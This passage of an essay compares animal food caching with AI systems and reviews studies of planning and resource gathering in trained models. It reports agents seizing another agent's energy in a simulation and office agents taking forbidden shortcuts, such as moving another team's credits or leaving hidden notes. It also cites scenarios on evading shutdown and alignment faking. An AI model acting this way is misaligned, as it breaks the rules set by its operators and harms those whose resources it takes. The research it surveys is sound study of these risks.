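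Animals inherit only a genome, and the human genome's roughly 3 billion letters are far too few to list the trillions of connections in a brain. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes therefore cannot directly specify a person's learned concepts and values, and must work through cruder signals of reward. Hubinger and colleagues accept that training an AI system has no such bottleneck, because it sets each weight directly. They think the genome's limited size may have pushed evolution towards compact, general abilities such as planning, so the lack of a similar limit in training weakens one of their reasons for expecting trained systems to search through possible options. Other pressures towards simplicity remain, since neural networks tend to fit simple patterns even when training does not explicitly reward simplicity.

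Turner also argued in 2022 that reward does not have to become the system's goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, as finding a fresh worm might strengthen a jay's habit of hiding worms without making the jay want "reward". On this view, one cannot infer a system's aims from its reward function. This is a reason not to assume that a trained system maximises its reward, but it is not evidence against the system having come to want resources.

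Nothing in a squirrel's life corresponds to training on human text. A language model is trained on many accounts of people who saved for winter, borrowed money or stockpiled supplies. It may gather resources because people in its position would, rather than from instinct or a habit produced by its own rewards. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting what humans write may require something like human reasoning, including the search for ways to reach a goal. If so, a model could learn foresight from text along with the behaviour. On the other hand, Tarsney cites an argument that language agents are easier to align with human aims than agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and therefore less risky.

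The critics seem right that evolution is poor evidence about how quickly or how often training goes wrong. But evolution is not needed to show that a system can perform perfectly in training and pursue something else afterwards, because the CoinRun agent did so.

The comparison with animals also fails once training ends, because developers usually stop changing the weights before they release a system and can copy it any number of times. Each copy starts with everything the system learned in training, as if a jay hatched already knowing which stump the rat visits. That learning then works like an instinct, because the copy has it before any experience of its own and keeps it even when the results are useless, unless the developers train the system again. The copy may still adapt within a single task, by using the information in front of it or by planning.

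## Do trained AI systems gather resources, and do they plan to?

Researchers can look for plans more directly in a neural network than in a jay, because nobody can watch a jay hide a nut and read from its brain what it expects tomorrow. With a network, they can record every number it calculates, change some of the numbers and run the same situation again. If the network plans, the plan should be somewhere in those numbers, and altering it should change what the network does.

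### Reading a plan inside a puzzle player

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks that had no component for predicting the results of moves. The networks still behaved as if they planned, and they did better at Sokoban when they had extra time to calculate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports the same benefit in a smaller version of the network, which did much worse on puzzles that need long-term planning.

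A large stock of rules of thumb might also look like planning from the outside. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Although its training was model-free, the network might still have learned to plan. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, judging them by their predicted consequences and acting on the result. A jay with foresight would have to meet nearly the same standard.

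Bush and colleagues ran the trained agent through 3,000 puzzles and recorded its internal numbers and its actions. For every square of the eight-by-eight grid, they noted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple programs, to predict each direction from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square.

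On new puzzles these probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must already have computed much of what the agent would do. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some puzzles the agent began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions improved, as they would if the agent was still working on its route.

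A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They changed the agent's internal numbers to mark the squares on the short path with its pattern for "never step here" and the start of the long path with its pattern for "step here". The agent solved the puzzle by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which of its three layers they altered. Random changes of similar size did this in 28 to 34 per cent. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, against 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

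This is better evidence of planning than any experiment on jays has produced, because the researchers changed the agent's plan and its behaviour changed to match. But Sokoban is a small world that the agent can see in full. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

### Choosing the rhyme first

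In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts the line, even though it writes only one word or part of a word at a time. They gave it a line ending in "grab it". Patterns of activity that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared inside the model before it wrote any of the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line leading up to "habit". In 25 other poems they inserted the pattern for a word of their choice, and the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their method may have missed some.

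Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They counted something as a plan only if an internal pattern caused the model both to write a particular word later and to prepare for that word. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the second word when it writes the first. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the pattern for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening it helped the middle-sized models that had got the answer wrong.

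The Qwen models did much less planning in rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the middle of the second line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original wording had. The models mostly began the second line with little plan, then drew on the sound of the first line as they approached the end. Even the largest model rarely planned several words ahead.

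Some other work from 2026 gives more support to the idea that models plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning of rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a definition that also requires the model to prepare for the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme is concentrated around the end of the first line, but that in ordinary text, information about later words fades steadily with distance. It suggests that the rhyme pattern emerges in larger models. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives less support, describing a "myopic planning horizon" in models that write out their reasoning step by step.

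Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later numbers from its internal state, although counting in twos takes no planning. Evidence from altering a model's internal patterns should therefore count for more than evidence that a probe can read them. Planning also improved with size within the Qwen family, so we should not expect the limits of a 14-billion-weight model to hold for much larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary training on text gives a model little reason to plan, because the text supplies the right preceding word even when the model fails to prepare for the next one. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from the words it actually wrote, so it may be under more pressure to plan.

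A model can also write down its plan and follow it without holding much of it internally, so these results set no upper limit on how far ahead a language agent can plan. They do show that networks can acquire some foresight without anyone building it in, though in these cases it involved boxes and rhymes rather than storing anything.

### What models write about power

An AI agent might gather resources because it was instructed to, because people do so in the text it learned from, because gathering earned reward in training, or because it has worked out that the resources will help. Several benchmarks show that models can acquire resources when a prompt pushes them to, but these results provide little evidence about what models do without such a prompt.

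In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue the kind of instrumental goals Bostrom described. They created InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned with human aims, and deception, but not resource gathering.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the scenarios to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published copies saved at successive stages of training. With these copies, the researchers could follow a tendency as it developed, much as a biologist working on Tinbergen's second question would study how caching develops in a young jay. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

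| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 29 |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 35 |
| After reinforcement learning | 9 |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Between the first and last stages in the table, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 times in 100. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion weights, the share of such answers also fell by the end, from 36 to 22 per cent.

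The evidence for the early rise is weaker. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak, compared with 88 per cent at the end. Two judges who each said yes to half of the answers at random would agree on 50 per cent.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for solving mathematics problems gives it little direct reason to acquire resources or protect itself. This fits the idea that training strengthens what it rewards, and counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning will push a model towards seeking power. But they also point out that the model may only have become less likely to express such reasoning. Some of the scenarios encourage bad answers, too. In one, a model organising a climate conference is asked how it would handle sceptics, including any steps that people might not notice, so a model that describes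 a secret plan is partly following instructions.

### Agents that run on energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled the agents. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still. Each energy source provided 50 units, and agents that ran out of energy died.

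The prompt explained these rules and the available actions but set no goal, yet the agents gathered energy. Alone on the grid for 200 steps, an agent run by GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units, although moving at every step would have used only 400. Agents could not use the surplus to reproduce in that experiment; Masumori and Ikegami added reproduction later. This looks like hoarding, but it is hard to say what drove it. The agent had been told that it would die without energy but not when the run would end, so gathering a surplus was a reasonable response to the rules. Most people would do the same if given these rules as a game.

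The agents' written plans are a poor guide to what they did. In one example from Masumori and Ikegami, an agent with 343 units of energy and several sources nearby writes about gathering resources more efficiently and possibly reproducing later, then stands still. It already had more than twice the 150 units needed to reproduce, and the population was well below the limit.

In another test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of energy anywhere. GPT-4o killed the other agent for its energy in 83 per cent of trials, and the two Gemini models did so in 50 per cent. The GPT-4.1 and Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials.

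Adding one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour did not change. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials in each condition, with GPT-4o going from five attacks to one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 times in 100.

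Masumori and Ikegami take the drop to mean that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a real survival instinct and not just strategic play. Imitation explains the result at least as well. The extra sentence did not change how much energy was worth to the agent, so an agent that attacked because it had worked out the value of energy had the same reason to attack with or without it. A model that continues a text as people would might write one ending for a story about starvation and another for a game.

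They propose that models absorb survival reasoning from human writing, but they did not test this. It can't be the whole explanation, because all eight models presumably learned from similar text yet behaved very differently. Their developers' later training may account for some of the difference. Someone could test this by running copies of one model from different stages of training through the same world. Alparslan and colleagues made a similar comparison using written answers.

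In another test, agents were prompted to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always went when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it had to cross poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always entered the poison. Some of the more capable models were therefore among the most willing to obey, which doesn't suggest that a drive to survive simply grows with ability.

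### Borrowed credits and a blocked path

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks resembling office work, which they carried out on a computer through typed commands. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. Three of the shortcuts involved acquiring something: credits from another team's budget, the use of an account with a larger allowance of computing power, or a transfer into a restricted reserve to make an audit pass. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so an agent had to discover it in the files and tools.

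Each task in the benchmark came in eight versions that differed in one or two respects, and software checked what the agent had done instead of relying on the agent's own account. The agents took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the number of these runs for six of the versions.

| What the rules said about the shortcut | Did the shortcut help? | Was the official route open? | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
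|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Forbidden, with success described as critical | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Vague | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| Allowed | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| Allowed | No | Yes | 1 |
| Forbidden | Yes | No | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, and telling agents that the task was critical had none. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version with the Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4.

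In most of these versions nobody had told the agents to take more than their share, and the rules often forbade it. A later review of the records confirmed 83 cases as shortcuts towards the task, and in 74 of them the agent had already tried the official route. An agent that used the shortcut as a means of finishing the task would behave this way, but so would one whose training had rewarded finishing tasks, whatever the method. The benchmark can't separate these explanations, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

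The amount taken also matters. In one run, an agent using the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from another team's budget. This broke a rule, but it was not hoarding, because the agent took only enough to cover the shortfall, much as a hungry jay might steal a single nut. In the same situation, an agent using GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a March 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues on resource acquisition and self-preservation in realistic settings. It too found low rates, but they were highly sensitive to prompt phrases that encouraged the agent to act independently.

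### Which animal tests have AI systems taken?

The closest these studies come to an outcome devaluation test is a comparison between a permitted shortcut that helped and one that did not. Agents took the useful shortcut in 17 of 210 runs and the useless one only once. If they had grabbed whatever was available out of habit, they would have taken both about equally often, so their choices depended on what the shortcut would achieve.

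This result matches the rat experiments only loosely, though, because nobody knows whether the ten models had ever earned a reward for such shortcuts, and here the setting itself made the shortcut useless. A trained response to situations in which a shortcut would finish the task could give the same result. A closer copy of the rat experiment would train an agent in a game where collecting coins always earned a reward, then tell it that coins no longer bought anything, and see whether it kept collecting them before any further training. The test of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was different, because the coin moved but kept its value.

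Masumori and Ikegami's simulation offers a rougher hint. Once agents had plenty of energy and could not reproduce because the population had reached its limit, those run by GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed put, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring. Extra energy was less useful when it could not go toward reproduction, and only GPT-4.1-mini seems to have responded to that change. But moving uses energy, exploring is not the same as gathering, and the experiment did not test the change in energy's value separately from other factors.

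Bush and colleagues came closest to testing an agent in new situations. They put their Sokoban agent in puzzles unlike those it had trained on, with extra boxes and targets or with walls that appeared and vanished, and they show examples in which it formed suitable plans. These examples were selected, and they concern planning rather than gathering. The language-model studies of gathering described here used energy, credits and computing power, which people often write about. A better test would give an agent an invented good whose invented use it could learn only from the files provided. If the agent collected the good after reading what it was for, neither earlier reward nor a familiar story about that good could explain the choice.

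Eibl-Eibesfeldt could raise squirrels with nothing to hoard, but it is harder to train a language model without exposing it to hoarding. The training text would have to exclude savings, stockpiles and harvests, and therefore many novels. A game-playing agent is easier to isolate, because the experimenters can choose everything it encounters, including whether storing anything is ever useful.

One of the office tasks resembled food caching. An agent handled support requests during a shift and could leave information for a later session, either through an official handover queue or, as a shortcut, in hidden notes. Hidden notes were rare, as this task and three others together produced only 13 shortcuts in 960 runs. But this is weak evidence of how readily the agents provide for later, because they had a permitted way to do it. Across all the tasks, agents completed the work by the official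 route in about 96 per cent of the runs where it was open. Most of them therefore probably did leave something for the next shift, but the task had told them to do so.
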